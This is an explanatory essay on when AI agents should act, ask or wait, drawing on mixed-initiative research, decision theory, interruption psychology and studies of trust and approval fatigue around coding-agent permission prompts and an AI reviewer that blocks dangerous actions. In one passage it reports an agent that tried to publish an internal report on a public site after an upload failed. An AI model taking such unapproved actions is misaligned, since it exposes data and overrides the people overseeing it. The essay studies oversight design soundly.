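# Interruptions and user trust: what research on mixed-initiative interaction predicts about AI agents that pause

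## What it means for a machine to interrupt, ask or hand back control

In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a machine can each start, steer or stop a step of a shared task. Researchers in human-computer interaction and artificial intelligence shaped the field in the late 1990s, when the machines were calendar assistants and programs that recommended films. The same ideas now apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages. Because either side can take the lead, the machine needs a rule for when to act, ask, wait or give the task back.

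Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a project that no longer builds, then turns to email while it works. Ten minutes later, the agent stops and asks the developer to approve or refuse a command that would delete a folder. The folder might hold only leftovers from old builds, in which case the question has taken a minute of the developer's time and left the agent idle until the developer noticed it. Or it might hold the only copy of last month's test data. To find out, the developer has to leave the email and work out what the agent was doing, but it is also possible to press "yes" without checking and go back to the email.

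How often an agent stops to ask depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which, according to Anthropic, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. In auto mode, now the default, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. For example, it blocks a forced delete if the conversation doesn't show which folder the command would affect, until the user names the exact path.

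### The dispute over agents and direct manipulation

Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about whether software should take the lead at all, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the question before two conference audiences in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, spoke for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which every action is quick, small and reversible, the user selects things by pointing, and the screen responds at once. One demonstration, FilmFinder, plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity and let the user narrow them to a few titles with sliders. The screen changed only in response to what the user had just done. Shneiderman considered this essential because people who can predict a system and feel in control of it will, in his view, take responsibility for what they do with it.

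Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted software that takes the initiative, learns its user's preferences and keeps running while the user does something else. Maes argued that people would have to delegate, much as they leave car repairs to a mechanic, because the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, its new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. In one example, a marketplace called Kasbah, a software agent would sell a user's second-hand CD. It would ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, finish within two months, and hold firm on price until near the end. The user sets all these terms before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them later.

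Shneiderman and Maes disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary and held that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms as long as the interface users saw stayed predictable. They disagreed partly because they had chosen different problems. Shneiderman designed for professionals with orderly data, while Maes designed for untrained people on the web. Maes had also deliberately chosen tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm. When someone in the audience raised cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do.

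A coding agent that can delete folders can do serious damage by mistake, and its user cannot settle every question in advance. The debate offered little guidance on what should happen when, partway through a delegated job, something comes up that only the user can decide.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, May 1999) proposed twelve principles for combining automation with direct control. For example, a system should consider the user's attention before interrupting, and it should ask when it is unsure of the user's goal, but take into account the disruption of asking needlessly. The test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut analysed the email the user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks of doing nothing, asking the user, or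 opening the calendar with a draft appointment, and chose among them. If it asked and got no reply, it waited for a time that depended on the same probability before its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

That September the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* ran three essays on the idea. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Hearst, Allen and colleagues describe it as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. James Allen adds, in a definition quoted by Jiang and Arkin (2015), that in the most general case roles are not fixed beforehand and the parties negotiate them as they work. In *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Horvitz argued for interweaving direct control and automation instead of choosing between them, and Curry Guinn addressed the difficult question of how to evaluate such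 systems.

Judging "the most appropriate time" is the hardest part, and it has become harder since. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, point out that the early principles were meant for short, bounded tasks such as search, whereas agents now share control with people over long tasks. They drew fourteen new principles from 106 papers, including that person and agent should renegotiate control as the phase and risk of the task change, and that agents should keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum because users tolerate them badly.

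### The kinds of pause

An interruption is an event that draws a person's attention away from what they are doing. Machines interrupt people for different reasons, and the person's situation varies too.

LookOut's question about the calendar was an offer of help. The user was reading mail, had not asked for anything, and could ignore the offer with no harm beyond the distraction.

An agent asks a clarifying question when a request leaves something open. If a developer writes "clean up the project", for example, the agent can't tell whether that includes the test data. Asking right away, while the developer still has the task in mind, is less disruptive than asking an hour later, when they are deep in other work. Claude Code's auto mode steers the agent towards continuing without such questions unless the user's instructions call for them.

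A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse one specific action before it runs. The person who set the task receives the prompt and may be watching the agent or doing something else. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of the gap is presumably due to content, since most prompts concern routine commands and plans contain more to disagree with. Anthropic also attributes the gap partly to habit. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many similar prompts. A high approval rate could therefore come from careful users whose agent behaves well or from users who have stopped reading the prompts, and the rate alone is not enough to tell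 which.

In a hand-back, the system reaches its limits and returns the task itself to a person. An automated car, for example, returns control to a driver who may have been looking at a phone and must take over while traffic keeps moving. Claude Code has a milder version. After the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns the job of reviewing to the user, who may well have chosen auto mode to avoid it.

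Escalation means stopping and referring a decision to a person with the authority to make it, who need not be the person who set the task. A customer-service agent that passes a large refund to a supervisor interrupts someone who has other work and has never seen the case. For a developer working alone, a permission prompt is also an escalation, but in a company the person who sees the prompt may lack the authority to decide. Anthropic describes one of its own agents that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for next steps. The user could answer the prompt but perhaps did not have the authority to make the report public.

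Much of the older research on interruption deals with notifications, such as the alert for a new email. A notification breaks into the user's own task, and the user then has to find the way back. If the user ignores it, the machine isn't held up. An agent's pause stops the agent's work as well, and the user may not be there to respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that if every file write and command needs approval, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". A developer who does may come back from lunch to find that the agent stopped two minutes after they left. Holding a question until the user is free spares the user but can also keep the agent idle longest, a conflict that doesn't arise with an email alert.

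Designers also have to decide what a system should do when the user doesn't respond. LookOut treated a lack of response as a refusal and withdrew. Claude Code waits at an ordinary permission prompt. When it runs in Manual mode with nobody present to answer, it denies any action that needs approval, unless the user has arranged for approval in advance.

### Trust, reliance and how researchers measure them

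A person's reaction to a pause involves both trust in the system and reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), whose definitions still dominate the field, describes trust as an attitude in which the person expects the system to help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system proceed, or accepting its output, without checking. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system but does not determine whether they do. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

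Compliance is also behaviour, and means responding to a system's alarm or prompt as it calls for. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, treat compliance as active and reliance as passive. A person complies by acting on an alarm, and relies by leaving the system alone when there is no alarm. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures both in airport security, where a diagnostic aid flags or clears each bag. Compliance is the share of bags flagged by the aid that the screener rejects, and reliance is the share of bags cleared by the aid that the screener also clears. If the aid flags 40 bags and the screener rejects 30 of them, compliance is 75%. If the aid clears 160 bags and the screener clears 152 of them, reliance is 95%.

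With coding agents, compliance and reliance are harder to tell apart. A developer who approves the folder deletion without reading the prompt has responded to it, which looks like compliance, but has also let the agent proceed without the check that the prompt was meant to ensure, which is reliance.

Researchers mostly measure attitudes with rating scales. Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of trust in use, sixteen of them based on self-report. On the most frequently cited scale, people rate how far they agree with twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable". Scales that researchers make up for a single study are even more common, and often consist of one question about how much the person trusts the system. To measure behaviour, researchers count how often people comply, let the system run, double-check it or take over from it, or they time how long people take to decide.

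Questionnaires and behaviour are both imperfect measures of trust. A questionnaire in the middle of a task is itself an interruption, which is a problem in a study of interruptions, and a questionnaire at the end depends on memory. Behaviour has causes other than trust, and a busy person may let a system run because they have no time to do anything else. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system when one has a high opinion of it and the other a low one.

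People's ratings of trust also do not reliably match their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work that found a strong relationship between the two and other work that found them far apart. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught more of its failures, 53.4% against 18.7%. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. One explained that AI was the only option for someone stuck at two in the morning. Such interviews cannot show how common this pattern is, but they do show that people can rely on a source because it is available and undemanding, even if it is not good.

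Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what the system can do. Too much trust encourages people to use automation where they should not. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject automation that would help, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers and undermined the benefits. Raising trust would have helped the mills, but it would not have helped the ship and might have made things worse. Calibration can also apply to parts of a system, so a developer might be right to trust an agent to rename variables but wrong to trust it with deletions.

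The behavioural counterpart is appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell good output from bad and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure it, and argue that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement rates are adequate measures of it. For example, a user who approves all 100 of an agent's proposed actions, 95 of which are sound, agrees with it 100% of the time and gets a good result 95% of the time, but catches none of the five mistakes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) similarly concludes that neither a high nor a low trust score establishes good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the person's action fits the risk.

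An agent that pauses therefore raises two questions. The first is how people judge it, including whether they find it careful or tiresome and whether they trust it more or less afterwards. The second is how the pause affects their reliance on the agent, specifically whether they check the steps that need checking and leave the rest alone. A pause may have a good effect on one and a bad effect on the other. For example, a developer may well think better of an agent that asked before deleting a folder, and for that reason stop looking at the steps it takes without asking.

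## The decision theory of acting, asking or waiting

Decision theory treats an interruption as one option among several. The machine estimates how good each option's possible outcomes would be for the user, weights them by their probability, and takes the option with the highest expected value. Horvitz worked this out for LookOut in 1999, and recent models of when an AI agent should ask its user make essentially the same comparison.

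### From a probability to a choice

The model begins with a goal, G, that the user may or may not have, and the evidence, E, that the system can observe. For LookOut, G was the wish to schedule something or look at the calendar, and E was the text of the email on the screen. The probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence, is written p(G|E), or p for short.

Suppose first that the system can only act or leave the user alone. The user either has the goal or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how good the outcome is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

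EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, G) + (1 − p) × u(wait, not G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each equation is a straight line. Waiting is better on the left, where the user probably doesn't want the service, and acting is better on the right. The lines cross at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. Setting the two equations equal gives

p* = loss / (loss + gain)

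The loss is how much worse it is to act than to wait when the user doesn't want the action, u(wait, not G) − u(act, not G). The gain is how much better it is to act than to wait when the user does want it, u(act, G) − u(wait, G). If the loss and the gain are equal, the system should act when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above 0.5. If the loss is nine times the gain, it should act only when p is above 0.9.

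The threshold p* depends on the user's situation. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so p* rises. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is reading, so p* falls. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

Asking adds a third line to the graph. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, so asking is better than acting when the user doesn't have the goal. When the user does have it, asking is usually worse, because the user has to answer a question before the system does what it could have done immediately. The line for asking can therefore lie above the other two in the middle of the graph. In that case there are two thresholds, and the system waits below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. *Proactive Service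 Agents* (2026) treats this as one case of a general result for any number of options, where each option has a line and the best choice at a given probability is the option whose line is highest.

### How LookOut applied the model

LookOut estimated p with a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. The classifier kept learning during use, because LookOut stored a message as another relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

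Users could replace the default values of the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set directly still implies a view about the utilities, even if the user has never thought about them.

Horvitz modeled timing separately, because even a welcome offer can arrive while the user is still reading. He recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools by hand. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveling off. LookOut used this curve to decide how long to wait before making an offer, and it could also fit a separate curve to each user.

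Several of Horvitz's twelve principles improve the numbers that go into the calculation. One is to limit the harm of poor guesses, for example by letting an unanswered question disappear. Another is to do less but do it correctly, so when LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week. A third is to give users an easy way to start or stop the service by hand, which limits the harm of a wrong decision in either direction. Systems should also remember recent exchanges and keep learning about the user, both of which improve the estimate of p. A coding agent could similarly limit the harm of a mistake by moving a folder to the trash instead of deleting it, which might make it unnecessary to ask first.

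### Whether to delete the folder

The coding agent from earlier is deciding whether to delete a folder that may hold old build files or the only copy of some test data. Let G mean "the user would approve this action". Waiting means leaving the folder alone and carrying on with other work. The utilities below are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Option | User would approve (G) | User would not approve (not G) |
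|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If p is the agent's estimate of the chance of approval, the expected utility is p for acting, 0.7 + 0.15p for asking and 0.9 − 0.7p for waiting. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.24, where asking and waiting are equally good, and 0.82, where asking and acting are equally good.

Suppose the developer is deep in other work, and the two utilities for asking fall to 0.75 and 0.5. Asking is now best only when the probability of approval is between 0.42 and 0.67, a narrower range than before. An agent that is 30% sure of approval would previously have asked, but now leaves the folder alone. An agent that is 75% sure would also have asked, but now deletes the folder, even though the developer would have refused one time in four. When interruptions are more disruptive, agents therefore more often either wait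 or act without asking. If the utilities for asking fell further, to 0.6 and 0.4, asking would never be the best option.

The agent might also hold the question until the developer is free. At p = 0.6, asking now is worth 0.65 and asking a free developer is worth 0.79, so waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the 0.79 by less than 0.14. That will often be true if the agent has other work to do, and less often if the rest of its work depends on the answer.

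Irreversible harm changes the result much more. If a wrong deletion has a utility of −4, with the other values as in the table, the agent should act without asking only when p is above 0.97. (A value of −4 is outside Horvitz's 0-to-1 scale, but rescaling all the values to fit would not change the thresholds.) The developer's workload then matters much less to the decision to act, because the threshold is still 0.95 when the developer is busy.

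### What an answer is worth

The utilities for asking apply if the developer reads the question and answers correctly. A correct answer leads to the best outcome in either column, which is worth 1 when the developer would approve and 0.9 when not. Asking is worth only 0.85 and 0.7, so the question itself lowers the utility by 0.15 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

In decision theory, an answer's value of information is the expected value of the best decision after hearing it, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. At p = 0.6, an agent that will get a correct answer can expect 0.96, compared with 0.6 if it deletes the folder immediately. The answer adds 0.36 and asking subtracts 0.17, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.95, the answer adds less than 0.05 and asking subtracts about 0.15, so it should not. If no answer could change what the agent does, the value of information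 is zero, however uncertain the agent is.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into agents based on large language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, simulates the likely answers to each candidate question and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise it acts. In one test, the agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient, with the same penalty per question, and it asked more questions in the medical case. The rule matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned those alternatives to each task and penalty. It did worse when the penalty was very high, scoring −0.96 at the highest level tested,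 where never asking scored 0.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also reports better task success with fewer questions. A third test, in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), had less favourable results. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested an adapted version of Dong's rule on eight language models that served simulated customers. They measured the burden on the user's attention by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or avoidable. On a scale of 0 to 100, the burden was 30.7 with the rule, slightly more than the 29.5 for agents that could ask without limit, and the rule also earned slightly less reward. A limit of one to three questions per task cut the burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward.

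The rule depends on the model's estimate of how much an answer will help, and that estimate may be poor. A limit on the number of questions doesn't require this estimate. But it counts a question about a preference only the user knows the same as one the agent could have looked up, and it doesn't change with how serious a mistake would be.

### Jobs with many steps

Horvitz's model covers one decision at a time, but an agent may take thirty steps, and a mistake in the third can spoil the rest. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how often an agent should stop during a long job so the user can confirm its work.

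In an initial study, eight people supervised AI agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same sequence. They looked at the final result (confirmation), and if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the start to find the first error (diagnosis). Then they told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo). Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

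The model makes four assumptions:

- A result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user does not know the task well and has to review the steps in order.
- An uncorrected error spoils the steps that follow.
- Once the user has verified a step, every earlier step counts as correct.

Each step has its own probability of success, and the chance of reaching step j without an error is the product of the probabilities along the way. If the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes at step j, the expected time to finish the job is

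T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) × best(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i + 1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m − 1)]

Here best(k) is the shortest expected time from a verified step k to the end. A computer can solve this by starting at the last step, which is always checked, and working backwards to find the best next check from each earlier step.

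Zhou and colleagues ran the model on a 16-step image-editing job in which a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step during diagnosis takes 3, and redoing a step takes 10. If each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, the model's schedule has a check after nearly every step. The number of checks drops quickly once accuracy passes 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end is enough. When four unreliable steps are in the middle of a job, the checks cluster around them.

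In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in jobs of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of job twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. People spent more time on checking but less on looking for errors and waiting for the agent to repeat work. Each check was also 38% shorter because there were fewer steps to consider.

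The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The study probably overstates the average saving, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, 87.5% to 93% per step, about a third of jobs would contain no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those.

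Supervising the agent was also the participants' only task, and between checks they looked at a screen that showed the agent was working, so it is unsurprising that 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. A check could interrupt a developer who has turned to email, and the model leaves out the time and effort of getting back to that work.

The placement of the checks seems to matter less than their number. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the model's schedule did only slightly better than placing the best number of checks at random, so a designer who gets the number roughly right may get most of the benefit.

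A more serious limitation is that the model counts only lost time. Under the model, the best plan for an agent that gets 99% of its steps right is to check once at the end, when the test data may already be gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Each of these checks is a single decision of the kind Horvitz described, with a large loss if the action is wrong.

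### Where the utilities come from

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid being interrupted in different states of attention. Their system estimated the probability of each state from signs such as typing, calendar entries and nearby conversation, then averaged the dollar values, weighted by those probabilities. People trained the system by watching videos of themselves at work and labelling each period as a high, medium or low cost of interruption.

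Horvitz and Apacible's models worked moderately well for the person they were built for. One participant's model predicted the right level of interruption cost 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common level. For another participant, the figures were 64% and 37%. When they applied each person's model to the other, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people did better, at 55% and 66%. A developer of AI agents who sets one interruption cost for all users faces the same problem.

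A system can learn about each user by asking questions, but asking interrupts them. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) used a small window that occasionally asked whether the user was busy. After several weeks, the program predicted four users' answers with 70–87% accuracy, and the users described the questions as somewhat annoying.

People may also mispredict how disruptive an interruption would be. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, object that most methods ask people to predict their preferences in hypothetical situations instead of recording them in real ones. Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, avoided self-report by measuring resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first step back in the original task. This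 measure is more objective, but it doesn't capture annoyance.

The harm from a wrong action also needs a utility, and it varies from one action to the next. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) based their permission decisions on the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment, and also cared whether they could undo the action. Few would want to put numbers on all of that for every command. Written rules, such as "always ask before deleting anything outside the build folder", are a modern counterpart of the thresholds that LookOut's users could set. A rule that tells the agent to ask still leaves the user to decide every case it covers, a limit that *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points to.

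Once the loss from a wrong action is large, its exact size hardly changes how confident the agent must be to act without asking. If the utility of a wrong deletion is −9 instead of −4, the threshold rises only from 0.97 to 0.98. But a threshold that high requires accurate probability estimates, because the agent has to distinguish a 95% chance of approval from a 99% chance.

### When the probability is wrong

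An agent's probability estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out as predicted. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model wrote the code, and a second copy reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the actual success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

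An error of that size would change what the agent does in the folder example, although the chance that code is correct is different from the chance that a user would approve an action. Suppose the developer is busy and the agent estimates p at 0.73 when the true figure is 0.35. The agent deletes the folder because its estimate is above 0.67, but with the true figure it would have left the folder alone. The error skips the range in which the agent would ask, so the developer never gets a question that might have corrected it.

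Lowering every estimate by a suitable amount can fix the average, but it does not help the agent tell its good work from its bad work. Kaddour and colleagues found that the models did this poorly. Given one success and one failure, a model that had reviewed the finished code rated the success higher only 51–58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An agent that assigned 35% to every task would be right on average but would make the same choice every time, which under the original utilities would be to ask.

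Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. It may also have made Gemini's and Claude's estimates better at separating successes from failures, but the sample was too small to be sure. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, reports improvements in both respects from correcting an agent's confidence using features of its whole run.

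The many-step model is also harder to apply because it needs a probability for every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that long tasks can succeed in many ways, so it is often unclear whether a single step is "correct". Its agents learn to predict whether the whole job will succeed, which is a better-defined target but does not identify which steps a scheduler should show the user.

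An agent can also estimate approval from the user's past decisions. The system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted whether users would let an agent access their data, with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident. Accuracy was 66.9% without a record of the user's earlier choices. Even 94.4% is below the 97% needed for an irreversible deletion.

Past approvals are also a doubtful guide if people gave them without reading. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, close to the 97% in its post on the new default. An agent that estimated p from those clicks alone would set it at 0.93 or more for a typical action, well above the 0.82 threshold for deleting the folder without asking under the original utilities. That would be an accurate estimate of how likely the user is to click "yes", but p should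 be the probability that the user would approve the action after considering it.

### When a question affects the next answer

Careless approval also lowers the value of asking. Suppose the developer catches only half of the bad deletions and approves the rest. With the original utilities, asking about a bad deletion is worth 0.25 instead of 0.7, and the range in which asking is best shrinks from 0.24–0.82 to 0.50–0.63. If the developer catches fewer than about 41% of them, asking is never the best option.

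If the developer catches only half of the bad cases, the agent should ask about the irreversible deletion only when it puts the probability that deleting is right between 0.80 and 0.94. Below 0.80 it should leave the folder alone, whereas with an attentive developer it could ask at a probability as low as 0.24. The prompt to an inattentive developer protects much less than it appears to, so the agent has to rely more on its own caution.

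The models described so far treat the user's attention as fixed, but approval fatigue may reduce it as questions accumulate. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people reviewing code written by AI agents, who wrote 28% fewer comments as approvals rose. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

A fixed penalty for asking leaves out how a needless question affects later prompts. Suppose a needless question lowers the chance that the developer will catch a later bad deletion by two percentage points, one deletion in ten is bad, and missing one lowers utility by 4.9 (from 0.9 to −4). The question then reduces expected utility by a further 0.02 × 0.1 × 4.9, or about 0.01, at each later deletion prompt. After fifteen such prompts, the further loss is about 0.15, the same as the question's immediate penalty.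 An agent that weighs each question separately will therefore ask too many, even if all its other numbers are right.

A model that includes this effect has to plan over the whole sequence of questions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) does so for systems that divide cases, such as images to classify, between an AI and a human expert. Its model tracks the expert's cumulative workload and treats the expert's accuracy as rising with practice, then falling with fatigue. Each referral changes the expected accuracy of the next, so the system can save the expert for difficult cases.

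Lost trust can carry over to later interactions, as fatigue does. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, presented 30 people with scenarios in which an assistant sometimes acted more or less independently than they wanted. A single misjudgment sharply lowered their trust even when the work was correct, and a return to the preferred behaviour did not always restore it. Wrongly skipping a question can therefore also lower the value of the agent's later actions. This is a reason to ask more at the start, whereas fatigue is a reason to ask less overall. The balance depends on how fast attention and trust fall and how well they recover, which decision theory cannot determine.

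## Psychological theories of interruption and trust, and what they predict

Psychology studies how quickly a person's attention and trust fall and how well they recover. One theory explains how interruptions affect memory. Others explain why people trust machines, how they respond to warnings, and how they reach an understanding in conversation. Most of this work predates AI agents, so we have to infer what it predicts about a coding agent that stops to ask a question.

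### What an interruption does to memory

When a prompt from a coding agent reaches a developer halfway through an email, the developer has to put one goal aside and find it again later. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that people do this with ordinary memory. Earlier models of problem solving had often assumed a special store that keeps goals in order and returns the right one as soon as a subtask is finished. Altmann and Trafton replaced it with a single quantity, activation, which determines how readily a memory comes to mind. The goal with the highest activation directs what the person does. In simplified form,

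activation = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. Activation climbs while the person concentrates on the goal, because n grows quickly. It declines when they turn to something else, because T keeps growing and n hardly does.

Suppose the developer spends two seconds on the thought "now answer the question about the budget", and then the prompt appears. If the developer doesn't think about the email again, the activation of that goal drops by 0.90 in the first ten seconds but by only 0.19 in the third ten seconds. The goal of dealing with the prompt is newer and therefore more active. Older goals also compete, and Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. Concentrating harder on each goal only partly solves the problem, because a strongly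 activated goal competes more strongly once it is out of date.

A suspended goal that has fallen below the interference level needs a boost from a cue, such as a half-written sentence on the screen. For the cue to work, the person must have had it in mind together with the goal before the interruption, when memory links the two, and must come across it again afterwards.

The theory makes predictions about the length, timing and warning of an interruption:

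- **Length.** Longer interruptions should be more disruptive, with most of the extra disruption in the first seconds. Some early experiments found that length made no difference. Trafton and Monk, in *Task Interruptions*, reply that those experiments used long interruptions, where the curve is nearly flat, or measured total working time instead of resumption lag. Hodgetts and Jones (2007), in *Reminders, Alerts and Pop-ups*, did find the predicted levelling off with interruptions of about 4 to 20 seconds.
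- **Timing.** An interruption should do least harm at a breakpoint, a boundary between two parts of a task where mental load is briefly low. The person has finished one goal and has little to remember about the next.
- **Warning.** A few seconds between the alert and the interruption, known as the interruption lag, let a person rehearse the next step and link it to something visible. A prompt that suddenly covers the screen removes that chance. The warning may need to be fairly long, since Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, found a reliable benefit from visible cues only when it lasted eight seconds.

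Demanding interruptions should also be worse than easy ones of the same length, because they leave less opportunity to rehearse the suspended goal. Awkwardly, this means a developer who reads a permission prompt carefully will find it harder to get back to the email than one who presses "yes" at a glance.

Trafton and Monk describe a rival account of the same effects, in which people who have had a few seconds to take in coherent, familiar material can store it where interruptions do little damage. On that view, whether the prompt arrived before the developer had taken in the paragraph matters more than how long the interruption lasted. Both accounts favour giving a warning, so a designer doesn't need to decide which is right before adding one.

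When an agent pauses to ask a question, the user must also recall the goal of the job they gave it. The developer started the repair job ten minutes ago and has been thinking about email since, so its details have faded. A prompt that repeats the developer's original request contains a cue that was in mind when the job began. A file path alone, if the agent found it on its own, may not be linked to anything the developer remembers. If the theory is right, an agent's questions become harder to judge the longer it has worked alone, at least when the prompt doesn't remind the user of the context.

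### What trust is based on

Memory for goals doesn't explain the developer's opinion of the agent. Lee and See trace trust in automation to information about the automation's performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether the person is using it as they intended). In trust between people, the counterparts are ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively.

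A pause can give users information about three bases of trust: the agent's performance, process and purpose. Users may count the unfinished job against its performance. If the agent always stops before deletions, they can learn something about its process. They may also conclude that the designers meant people to stay in charge, which concerns purpose. Lee and See argue that people draw inferences from one basis to another, and that trust is more robust when it has several bases rather than one.

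Trust also affects the evidence that later trust is based on. People tend not to use automation they distrust, so they don't see it work and have little reason to change their minds. People who trust it use it more and watch it less, so their trust can keep growing even if it occasionally fails. This feedback can turn a small initial difference between two people into a large one, until one delegates everything and the other nothing. It is especially strong for systems that carry out actions, such as coding agents, because people can observe them only while relying on them. A user can still inspect a coding agent's work afterwards, though.

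In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, and people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Trust tended to follow the automation's worst behaviour, and early unreliability still affected trust after the automation improved. An agent that stops for no apparent reason in its first hour should therefore lose more trust than one that stops just as often at points the user can anticipate.

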